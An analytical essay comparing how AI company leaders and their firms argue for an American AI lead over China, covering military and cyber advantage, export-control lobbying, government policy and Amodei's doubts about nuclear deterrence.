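Anyone planning a war has too little data. The fighting in Ukraine has produced a lot of data about drones, but there is none from a modern war between the United States and China, and each country hides what its radars and jammers can do. Amodei used particle physics as an example of missing data, because brilliant theorists cannot choose between theories until someone builds a bigger accelerator. A brilliant military planner who doesn't know how the enemy's air defences work has much the same problem.

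Wars are also hard to predict. Amodei pointed out that even an incredibly powerful AI could forecast only slightly further ahead than today's computers in a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity. If wars are chaotic in the same way, AI will help less with grand strategy than with flying drones.

The way companies train AI suggests the same. Amodei told Patel he was very confident that AI would master tasks whose results can be checked, such as coding, but had a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. War planning belongs in the second group, since a war plan is hard to check without fighting the war.

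Human institutions also slow adoption. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's coding tool is easy to set up, but large companies take many months longer than start-ups to adopt it because lawyers, security staff and several layers of managers have to approve it. An army has all of these, and it also has to retrain its soldiers and persuade commanders to trust their lives to the new system.

These limits mostly don't apply to cyberattacks. An attacker who has a copy of the target's software can try a million attacks on it in private and find out at once which ones work. The software provides most of the data, and the attacker doesn't need a factory. Human institutions do slow defenders, who may have to get thousands of organisations to install an update. A lead in AI should therefore produce cyber power well before it produces an unbeatable army of drones.

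A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around Amodei's bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to get past most of them over time. For example, AI might design robots that build factories much faster than people do.

But a country with a short lead may not have that time. Amodei reminded Patel that even the Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. A lead of 12 to 24 months, which is what Anthropic hopes for, is too short to get around a bottleneck that takes five years to overcome.

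### What must be true for a lead to be enough

For a lead to win wars (strength 2), the leader's AI must be good enough to make a difference in battle against the rival's, however many months ahead it is. The leader's armed forces must put such AI to use before the rival's do, and its factories must build enough weapons from the new designs while the advantage lasts. Any confrontation must also come during that period, unless AI research keeps renewing the lead.

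The Marines in Amodei's analogy would beat the medieval swordsmen because their rifles and ammunition are already made. A country whose AI is three years ahead might have designed better weapons but not yet built them.

The confrontation could be a negotiation rather than a war. Amodei told Patel that he expected one or more critical moments, or a critical window, in which AI would give one side a large advantage in national security. He expected some kind of negotiation over the world order to follow, and wanted democracies to have "a strong hand" in it. He did not want them to just announce that they were in charge, partly because "the other side is always catching up". In a negotiation, the leader may only need to convince its rival that the rival would lose a war. But a rival that expects to catch up within a year has good reason to delay an agreement.

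A lead that defeats any cyber defence (strength 3) requires no new factories, but the standard is very high. The leader's AI must find a usable flaw in every system before the owner finds and fixes it, and must reach machines that are not connected to the internet. It must also succeed against a rival that knows its own AI is weaker and disconnects its most important computers or replaces them with simpler ones.

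A country could break into most of the world's computers and still not gain a decisive military advantage. It would probably fail to break into the systems that matter most in a war, such as those that control nuclear weapons, because governments protect those most carefully.

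## Do the leaders of other AI companies make the same argument?

The leaders of most other large AI companies also want the United States and its allies to be ahead in AI, but they give different reasons. Amodei expects that a long enough lead would win wars. His peers talk mostly about democratic values, technical standards, prosperity or market share. In their best-known statements, they only call for democracies to stay ahead, which is strength 1 on the five-point scale.

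### Altman proposed a coalition first

Sam Altman proposed much of the same plan in a *Washington Post* op-ed on 25 July 2024, nearly three months before Amodei described the entente. Altman called control of AI the "urgent question of our time", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. He argued that either the United States and its allies would build AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to strengthen their own power.

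Altman made four proposals. The first, which Lockwood quotes in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, was for "robust security measures to ensure that our coalition maintains the lead". The others were for infrastructure that would give American companies enough compute, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms, which Altman thought would require talking to China.

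The op-ed had no equivalent of Amodei's "stick". Altman did not ask for military superiority or explain what the coalition would do about countries that stayed outside it. The weapons he wrote about were the "next-generation cyberweapons" he feared autocracies would build. In the same passage, which OODA Loop (2024) reproduced, he quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would "become the ruler of the world".

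Altman's op-ed is at strength 1 on the scale. Putin's claim would be at least a 2, but Altman presented it as a dictator's dark warning and did not say whether he agreed. The op-ed's warning about cyber power does not raise the rating, because a cyberweapon can be much better than today's without defeating every defence.

Altman has continued to contrast democracies with autocracies in his appearances before Congress, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that American models were the best in the world, though their lead was hard to measure and not very long.

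By October 2026 Altman was more confident about the lead. In *Sam Altman专访* (2026), 虎嗅网's edited Chinese version of his Politico interview, he said OpenAI's best unreleased models were far ahead of any Chinese company's. He wanted the United States to lead but objected to policies that would let only Americans benefit. He also doubted that chip controls, one of the main ways to keep the lead, could settle the rivalry in the long run, because a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can be sent over the internet.

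That objection is only partly convincing. Anyone who has stolen or downloaded a model can send it across a border in hours, but the number of copies a country can run still depends on its chips. So even if chip controls fail to keep an ability from a rival, they may still limit how much the rival can do with it.

### Altman's objection to a single winner

In the same interview, Altman said AI could go wrong if people lost control of it or if someone concentrated too much power in the name of safety. He accused Anthropic of wanting a single laboratory to hold the technology and hand out its benefits. Amodei has not proposed that in his essays on strategy, where he describes a coalition of states and lists AI companies among those who might abuse AI. But Altman's complaint does apply to the general idea of safety through exclusive control. In August 2026, TechRadar quoted him criticising people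 who are so nervous about AI's risks that they "feel a need to protect the world".

That October, Altman described three possible endgames to OpenAI's staff, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. 龙 reported their accounts in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*.

- An international body would enforce safety standards for AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Altman preferred this option, which he and two OpenAI colleagues had already suggested in May 2023.
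- The main AI companies would in effect merge their work in one institution, like the physics laboratory CERN, and supply new models to the countries taking part. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- One company would get AI that improves itself, grow overwhelmingly rich and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need.

Sam Altman said of the last of his three AI endgames, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). He had included it only for completeness.

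The third endgame is a decisive advantage held by a company instead of a country. Altman rejects it because he thinks nobody should have so much power. That reason would also apply to a country in the same position, though he still wants the United States to lead. He prefers an AI version of the IAEA, which is also very different from the entente. It would need every country that builds frontier models to take part, including China, whereas Amodei would start with democracies and admit others later. Altman conceded that the first two options needed a great deal of coordination, and said that OpenAI could not let its competitors gain on it in the meantime.

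### Google drops a pledge

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's clearest statement on the subject in *Responsible AI*. They wrote that they "believe democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They wanted companies and governments with those values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

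Hassabis and Manyika cited the "global competition" for AI leadership as the backdrop to a change in Google's AI Principles. The 2018 principles had ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons or surveillance, and the new ones do not, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Hassabis and Manyika did not name China or claim that a lead would win wars.

Google now assesses each project by whether its benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Its old rule excluded missile-targeting software, but its decision on such a request would now depend on how it judges the missile, the customer and the war.

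A leader's rhetoric is a poor guide to what the company will do for the military. Amodei makes much stronger claims about military power than Hassabis does, yet Anthropic lost its government business by refusing certain uses of its models, while Google supplies the Pentagon.

Hassabis defended the change ten days later. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was especially able to. It could, for example, help defend against cyber and biological attacks that use AI. He hoped research could push defence "asymmetrically ahead" of offence. He also said he still personally opposed lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Amodei would let democracies have them under close supervision.

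A lead of defence over offence would be different from a lead of one country over another. If defence were far enough ahead, it would protect a country even from a rival with equally good AI, and the rival could have the same protection without threatening anyone. If Amodei is right that no defence would hold against the country with the most powerful AI, achieving Hassabis's aim would protect other countries from criminals and equally matched rivals, but not from that country.

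### Hassabis wants rules for everyone

Hassabis is also the most consistent critic of the race among these leaders. On the day he spoke of threatened democratic values, Axios (2025) published other remarks in which he called for working together on AI. "But it has to be international," he said. "Otherwise you'll get nations competing and other things like that." He had no specific plan for achieving this. In an April 2026 interview reported by Fortune (2026), he again asked for more international cooperation, especially on safety, but admitted that it was "very hard with geopolitics as it is today".

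In July 2026, Hassabis complained in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* of an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. The essay mentions neither China nor democracies. He proposes that the United States set up a standards body, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government, as in the American system for regulating stockbrokers.

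At first, companies would voluntarily give this body their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis hoped the American rules would become shared international standards.

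Access to the American market would thus serve part of the purpose that chip denial serves in Amodei's plan. A Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to submit its models for testing. But a company could avoid the tests by selling only elsewhere, and a Chinese model built for the army would never be sold in the American market. Hassabis's proposal could therefore make commercial AI safer without affecting the military balance.

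Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agree on some points. All three want outside testing of frontier models and want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). At a G7 meeting that summer, company leaders proposed that the assembled democracies share oversight of AI with the companies through a common framework for standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) called for governments and civil society to help set those standards. The G7 proposal would also bring democracies together, but to regulate AI rather than to outcompete autocracies.

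Altman and Hassabis had both accepted the possibility of a slowdown before Amodei called for one in September 2026. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman talked with the White House in July about building tools to pace AI development. He wanted the government, not any one company, to decide whether to use them.

### Zuckerberg starts from the same fear about hacking

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an essay called *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. In a passage on data centres, he wrote that American communities would have "greater prosperity and security if America and its allies lead in AI". He was concerned that it is harder to build infrastructure in the United States than in China. On its own, the quoted sentence is at strength 1.

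Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg comes close to the premise behind strength 3. He wrote that if only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they "could likely break into almost any technical system". Amodei had written much the same in January about sufficiently powerful AI. Both think the danger comes from one side having much better AI than everyone else. Amodei concludes that democracies should be that side, while Zuckerberg thinks everyone should have the technology so that defenders can find and fix the flaws attackers would use.

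Zuckerberg's solution has two problems. Defenders need time to install fixes even when their AI is as good as the attacker's, and if companies let anyone download their models, the Chinese armed forces can download them too. He partly addresses the first problem, because he expects defenders to have more compute and sometimes better models, and he wants companies to give the government early versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems. He is therefore proposing a small lead for defenders inside a country, alongside wide access for everyone else.

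Zuckerberg and Amodei also share the goal of American leadership but draw opposite conclusions about distillation. Zuckerberg, thinking of what American companies could learn, defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and said the United States could not lead if it restricted itself in this way, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei was thinking of what Chinese companies could copy when he named "stopping industrial-scale distillation" as one of three priorities in an Anthropic statement on downloadable models the month before.

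Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 to run its AI work, has written more directly about the military stakes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote before joining, warns that rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance.

### Customers, war and the White House

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a commercial version of the argument at the May 2025 Senate hearing where Altman also testified. He said the main factor in whether the United States or China won would be "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries build their systems on American software, they will not easily switch to a slightly better Chinese model. A lead in adoption could outlast a lead in model quality, but it would do little to help win a war.

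Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, responded on Twitter in September 2017 to the Putin remark that Altman would later quote. He said that competition between nations for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". His comment doesn't fit on the scale because he was warning about the contest itself, not about losing it. He also made it nine years ago, before his own company joined the race.

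On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary safety agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Musk, Zuckerberg and Amodei attended, and Greg Brockman represented OpenAI, TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* reported.

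The leaders' reported remarks were about safety, although President Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said, "Safety is how trust is earned". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg spoke of audits and the need for public confidence. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Signing it does not commit a company to any particular view about what a lead over China is for.

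### What sets Amodei apart

| Leader and statement | Why democracies should lead | How they should keep or use the lead | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2024 | To spread AI's benefits and keep autocracies from using AI to entrench themselves | Security, infrastructure, clear export rules, new norms | 1 |
| Hassabis and Manyika, February 2025 | To build AI on democratic values | Cooperation between like-minded companies and governments | 1 |
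| Smith, May 2025 | To win the world's customers | Wide adoption abroad | 1 |
| Zuckerberg on data centres, August 2026 | For prosperity and security | Faster building at home | 1 |
| Amodei, 2024–2026 | To avoid military domination and limit repression | Chip denial, AI for armies and intelligence services, a coalition | 2 in the entente plan; up to 4, with hedges, in January 2026 |

Altman called for a coalition before Amodei did, but Amodei's military claim sets him apart from the other leaders. He describes how a lead in AI could be used on a battlefield, and he wants to use that superiority to get rivals to accept the coalition's terms. He also gives denying chips to rivals a far more central role than the others do.

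Some of the difference may be due to length, since a leader who privately expects AI to decide wars might leave that out of a short op-ed. That explains less in the case of Hassabis, who had a whole essay to himself in July 2026 and wrote about testing.

The leaders' reasons affect how long the lead has to be. For Smith's, models only a few months ahead could be enough, if they win customers who then stay. For Hassabis's, the United States has to be important enough for other countries to copy its standards. Amodei's requires the longest lead, because a military advantage has to last until new weapons reach the field.

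## What have the companies asked the US government to do?

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public suggestions for a national AI Action Plan. Thousands replied, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but neither said in its filing that a lead would win a war, so both filings are at strength 1 on the five-point scale, well below Amodei's essays.

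An executive order of January 2025 had already made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI, so companies that wrote of "dominance" were repeating the government's word. Vice President Vance had also told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because the company presented AI's risks as matters of national security.

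### Anthropic: chips, tests and locks

Anthropic (2025) told the White House to expect powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027. It feared that adversaries would build such AI with American chips, steal it from American companies, or use it for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Anthropic's most detailed requests were about chips. It wanted export controls to cover the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the existing rules. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training, when a model learns from a vast body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to each problem and learns from the ones that score well, so a chip that generates text quickly is very useful. In July 2025 Anthropic explained that the speed of generating text depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. Huawei's chips had more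 raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory speed. A rule that measured only raw computing power would therefore not account for the memory speed that made the H20 valuable.

Anthropic also wanted to tighten the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its final days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 could buy unlimited American AI chips, most faced caps, and China and a few others remained barred from buying them. Buyers in the middle tier could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards their country's cap.

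Smugglers could exploit this by splitting up their orders. Thirty front companies buying just under 1,700 chips each would together have about 51,000. For comparison, Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 chips. Anthropic asked the government to lower the 1,700-chip threshold but left the new number to the government.

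Export controls achieve much less if a rival can steal the finished model, because the rival then gets the results of training without needing the chips. Anthropic therefore asked for new security standards for data centres, faster security clearances for company staff, and regular exchanges of intelligence about threats. It also wanted intelligence agencies to treat adversaries' AI development as a top priority.

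Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American, for dangerous abilities. If the evidence showed critical risks to national security, it thought the law should require developers to test for them. It reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions about such weapons, even from users with obvious bad intent. Anthropic did not think R1 knew enough to be a direct threat, and its case for testing was mainly about later models.

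The other two requests were much larger. Anthropic asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. It projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Without the new power, it warned, companies might move their work to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, where models would be easier to steal. It also asked the government to identify every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to give them AI for those tasks.

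On military advantage, Anthropic wrote that AI could give the United States "strategic advantages when properly leveraged". It asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to use all their existing powers to adopt AI faster. Its remarks about cyberattacks concerned preventing them. Only five weeks earlier, Amodei had warned in his DeepSeek essay that China might use AI to take a commanding lead in everything. The filing did refer officials to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes the entente strategy, for more on the implications of powerful AI.

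### OpenAI: state laws, copyright and customers abroad

Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI as its vice president for global affairs, said the threat was a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He said the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing". He expected China to pressure poorer countries into using its AI, as it had with Huawei's telecoms equipment, and feared that Beijing could order DeepSeek to manipulate models that other countries had built into their infrastructure.

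Lehane's first request was for relief from state laws. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. He wanted companies to work voluntarily with the federal government, which would test their models and share intelligence about threats. In return, Congress would shield them from state rules on the security of frontier models. He argued, correctly, that states could enforce their laws on American companies more easily than on Chinese ones. But he did not estimate how much those laws would shrink the lead, and most state bills never become law.

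Second, Lehane asked for a right to train AI on copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. He wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Platformer thought it was absurd to claim that America would immediately lose the AI race if its companies had to pay for licences. Without fair use, the companies would have to pay for data, but they would lose access to it only if they could not get licences. Google made a better case in its filing when it complained of long and unpredictable negotiations with copyright owners, since a company that trains on much of the internet would need agreements with a huge number of them. But Congress could solve that problem by setting a standard fee, which would pay the owners and keep the data available.

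OpenAI and Anthropic mostly agreed about China. Lehane suggested extending controls to chips needed for "large-scale inference and RL training", a description that fits the H20 well, though he did not name it. The companies disagreed about other countries. Anthropic saw the middle tier mainly as a place where chips could leak, whereas Lehane wanted to move most of its countries into the top tier and abolish that tier's caps. Governments would qualify by using AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. Only countries with a record of letting chips through to China would stay in the middle tier.

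Lehane also asked the government to help get power lines and data centres built faster, and to adopt AI more quickly itself. Government approval of a cloud service took 12 to 18 months, he wrote, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He wanted the government to pay for custom models, trained on secret data, for jobs such as analysing satellite images and "classified nuclear tasks". He did not say what the nuclear tasks were, or claim that the models would give the United States a decisive advantage.

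One of the democratic principles in OpenAI's filing is that governments should not use AI "to threaten or coerce other states". Taken literally, that would rule out the "stick" in the entente strategy, and might even rule out deterrence, since deterring an attack means threatening to retaliate. OpenAI presumably meant to rule out aggression, because it offered in the same filing to build models for national security. But Lehane did not explain how to tell a legitimate threat from coercion.

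### Three more answers to the same rule

All the large companies asked the administration to revise the Diffusion Rule, but they wanted different changes (Meyer, 2025, *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*).

Google objected in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) that the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It supported the rule's security goals and wanted "balanced" controls. It warned that America's lead was "not assured", but named China only in a passage about patents. Google also asked the government to override state laws on frontier models with federal law, support fair use, and shield developers from liability when others misuse their models.

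Google wanted any testing of frontier models to be voluntary. It proposed that companies work with their home government on tests and that other countries accept the results. Hassabis's July 2026 plan was considerably stricter and would allow tests to become compulsory.

Microsoft's Brad Smith opposed the caps on middle-tier countries in a blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. He argued that customers in friendly countries in that tier, such as Switzerland, Poland and Israel, would not build on American technology if they feared a cap might later cut off their supply, and would turn to China instead. He wanted to abolish the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's submission to the White House asked for a modern power grid, access to government data and more use of AI in defence.

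Meta cared most about open models, which anyone can download. It called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China", according to Platformer, and argued that restricting their export would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. But Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Meta's Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. Open American models may help counter Chinese influence over other countries' software, but they cannot give the United States a military lead, because China can download them too.

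The companies agreed more on enforcement. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all wanted more resources for the part of the Commerce Department that enforces chip export controls, and Just Security found similar requests in most of the submissions it compared. However, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the controls were hurting American companies without slowing China much.

### OpenAI turns to electricity

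OpenAI's later proposals were mostly about electricity. In June 2025, its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* suggested an American AI Leadership Reserve, in which the government would sign long-term contracts for compute. Investors would be surer of getting their money back, so data centres and the power stations that supply them would be easier to finance.

That October Lehane (2025) warned the White House of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. He asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice what the United States had added in 2024. This would cover the whole country's needs, including the replacement of old power stations, whereas Anthropic had wanted its 50 gigawatts for AI alone.

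The comparison with China is less informative than it looks, because China also builds power stations for its factories and cities, and much of its new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. Anthropic counts cheap energy among China's strengths and thinks China's main shortage is chips. The better argument for the target is that American companies need the electricity, however much China builds.

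Lehane also asked for tax credits for AI data centres, a national stockpile of copper and other materials, and a "Classified Stargate". Stargate is OpenAI's data-centre programme, and the classified version would use private money to build centres for secret government work. He said this would support "the next generation of defense and intelligence capabilities", but he did not say what the United States could do to a rival with those capabilities.

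### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

By May 2026 Anthropic's published views were much closer to Amodei's. Its paper *2028* called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to powerful AI. It divided the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, partly because better models also attract more users.

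In the first scenario, Washington tightens its controls, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. Chinese companies sell AI only to a few autocracies. Other countries want to join the coalition with the best AI, which gives American companies a larger market and the coalition more influence over the rules. That strengthens the lead and attracts more members. Washington can then press Beijing to cooperate on AI safety and trade.

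In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world. Chinese military hackers break into critical systems in the United States and most other countries.

Neither scenario covers the possibility that Washington tightens its controls and China keeps up anyway. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it argues that Chinese engineers cannot make up for this with better ideas alone. But a third scenario would have shown the policy's downsides if that judgement is wrong.

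Anthropic also makes a stronger military claim in this paper than it did in 2025. In the first scenario, America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. If it does so because a rival expects to lose, the paper implies strength 2, like the entente plan. Its cyber claims are milder. American defenders use AI to keep Chinese hackers out, and Anthropic does not suggest that the United States could break into any Chinese system, which would be strength 3.

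The paper makes three requests:

1. **Close the loopholes.** Anthropic wants action against chip smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment. As evidence of smuggling, it cites federal charges against three people, one of them a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over $2.5 billion worth of servers.
2. **Stop distillation.** Congress could make clear that copying models through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and make it easier for American companies to warn one another and the government.
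3. **Promote American AI abroad.** If countries build on American chips and models now, Chinese companies will have fewer places to sell theirs.

None of these requests would make American hospitals, factories or armed forces adopt AI faster, although slow adoption is part of how democracies lose in the second scenario. Anthropic says earlier in the paper that democracies should speed up adoption, but it leaves this out of the list. It also says it will not focus on resilience. The first and third requests can conflict, because every shipment of American chips abroad creates another place where a Chinese company might rent them. Anthropic's answer is to export "trusted" systems, which would require someone to keep checking who uses them.

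Anthropic says the contest has no finish line, yet it calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and hopes to lock in a lead. These views are compatible if an early lead helps the leader stay ahead, as Anthropic believes. But if the contest never ends, there is no obvious date for ending the controls, and the paper does not say what China would have to do for the US to lift them.

### What the government did

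In the foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, reprinted with experts' comments in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would gain "broad economic and military benefits". That claim is still strength 1, because a military benefit can be much smaller than victory.

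In its AI plan, the White House adopted many policies that the companies had requested. It promised faster permits for data centres, more federal use of AI, and continued testing of frontier models for national security risks. The government kept the testing body but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The plan also called for features that would let officials locate advanced chips, Defense One (2025) reported. Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, one of which promoted exports of American AI, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

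Anthropic said in July that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. The two do overlap, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the plan, because OpenAI and Google had also asked for faster permits and more federal adoption, and Anthropic's submission had praised the administration for making energy a priority from its first day. Anthropic also wanted the government to require public reporting on safety tests, but did not get this. It opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, calling the ban too blunt.

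Anthropic lost several arguments over chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements and would later replace the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. This freed Microsoft and Google from the caps they had complained about and made Anthropic's proposed 1,700-chip amendment moot.

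The administration restricted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, a month after Anthropic's filing, but lifted the restriction in July. Anthropic objected that the sales would make up for China's shortage of AI chips. On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed its policy on the H200, a much more powerful chip. Officials' default had been to refuse licences for China, but they would now decide case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

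Under the new policy, an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register. These conditions help officials identify who is using the chips, but they do not stop an approved Chinese company from using the chips to train better models. Eleven days after the new policy, Amodei condemned such sales in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

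Later decisions were closer to what Anthropic wanted. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. The reminder clarified a requirement from 2023, as Greenberg Traurig noted, so it did not add a new control.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. In its May paper, Anthropic had cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

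In January, the House passed a bill to stop this use of foreign data centres, four months before Anthropic asked for this in its paper. The White House had also published a memo on distillation before Anthropic asked for action against distillation. Anthropic could have lobbied privately earlier, but the dates give no reason to credit it with either policy.

Microsoft was still dissatisfied in July 2026, when Smith complained of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*).

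### Do the requests follow from the threats?

A request follows from a threat if granting it would make the threat smaller, whether or not the company would also profit.

| Company | Stated threat | Main requests | Do they follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adversaries build, steal or misuse powerful AI | Chip controls, model testing, laboratory security, 50 gigawatts, federal adoption | Controls, testing and security do. Power does if a shortage would drive companies abroad. Much of the adoption request, such as faster tax processing, has little to do with adversaries. |
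| Anthropic, May 2026 | China draws level and uses AI for repression and military power | Close chip loopholes, stop distillation, export American AI | The first two do. Exports would limit Chinese influence but could create new loopholes. |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | China overtakes the United States by 2030 and spreads authoritarian AI | Relief from state laws, fair use, wider exports, infrastructure, federal adoption | Exports and infrastructure do. Relief from state laws and fair use do only if losing them would cost much of the lead, which OpenAI did not show. |
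| OpenAI, October 2025 | China builds power stations much faster | 100 gigawatts a year, tax credits, classified data centres | More power would help American AI, but China's total capacity is a poor measure of how much is needed. |
| Google, March 2025 | America's lead is not assured | Balanced export controls, federal override of state laws, fair use, voluntary testing | Only loosely, because so general a threat could justify almost any policy that helps American companies. |
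| Microsoft, early 2025 | Capped countries turn to China for AI | Abolish the caps, keep the security standards | Yes, for keeping customers. More chips abroad could also mean more smuggling, which the standards are meant to limit. |
| Meta, March 2025 | Chinese open models set the world's standard | No export controls on open models, fair use | Open models do, though China's armed forces can use them too. Fair use has the same gap as in OpenAI's case. |

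## Does anyone say a lead could disarm a rival?

Among AI company leaders, Amodei has come closest to saying that a lead could disarm a rival. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI, which is strength 4 on the five-point scale (a lead may undo a nuclear deterrent). He feared that an autocracy would use AI this way against democracies. He did not propose that democracies do it to their rivals, which would be strength 5.

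### The nuclear passage

The paragraph follows a list of ways to seize power with AI, such as drone armies and mass surveillance. Amodei expected some readers to reply that nuclear weapons would protect a country from all this, since it could threaten a nuclear response to a drone invasion. He was "not totally sure" of that, and suggested three ways in which powerful AI might weaken the threat:

1. It could find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines.
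2. It could conduct influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure.
3. It could launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches.

He added that an attacker might be able to take over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate.

Amodei called the three methods "possible", but said that they might not be feasible and that the deterrent might still work. He argued that the stakes were too high to take the risk. Near the start of the essay, he wrote that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood" about any of the dangers it described.

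He developed the argument in two footnotes. In footnote 33, he wrote that nuclear-armed democracies should make their deterrents more secure against powerful AI. But he warned them not to assume this would solve the problem, because nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or which defences will work against it.

Footnote 34 covers the case in which the defender's nuclear weapons still work but the attacker bets that the defender won't use them. Amodei thought it was unclear whether "we" would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm, even if it had a substantial chance of conquering the country. A drone attack might be more severe than a conventional attack but less severe than a nuclear one.

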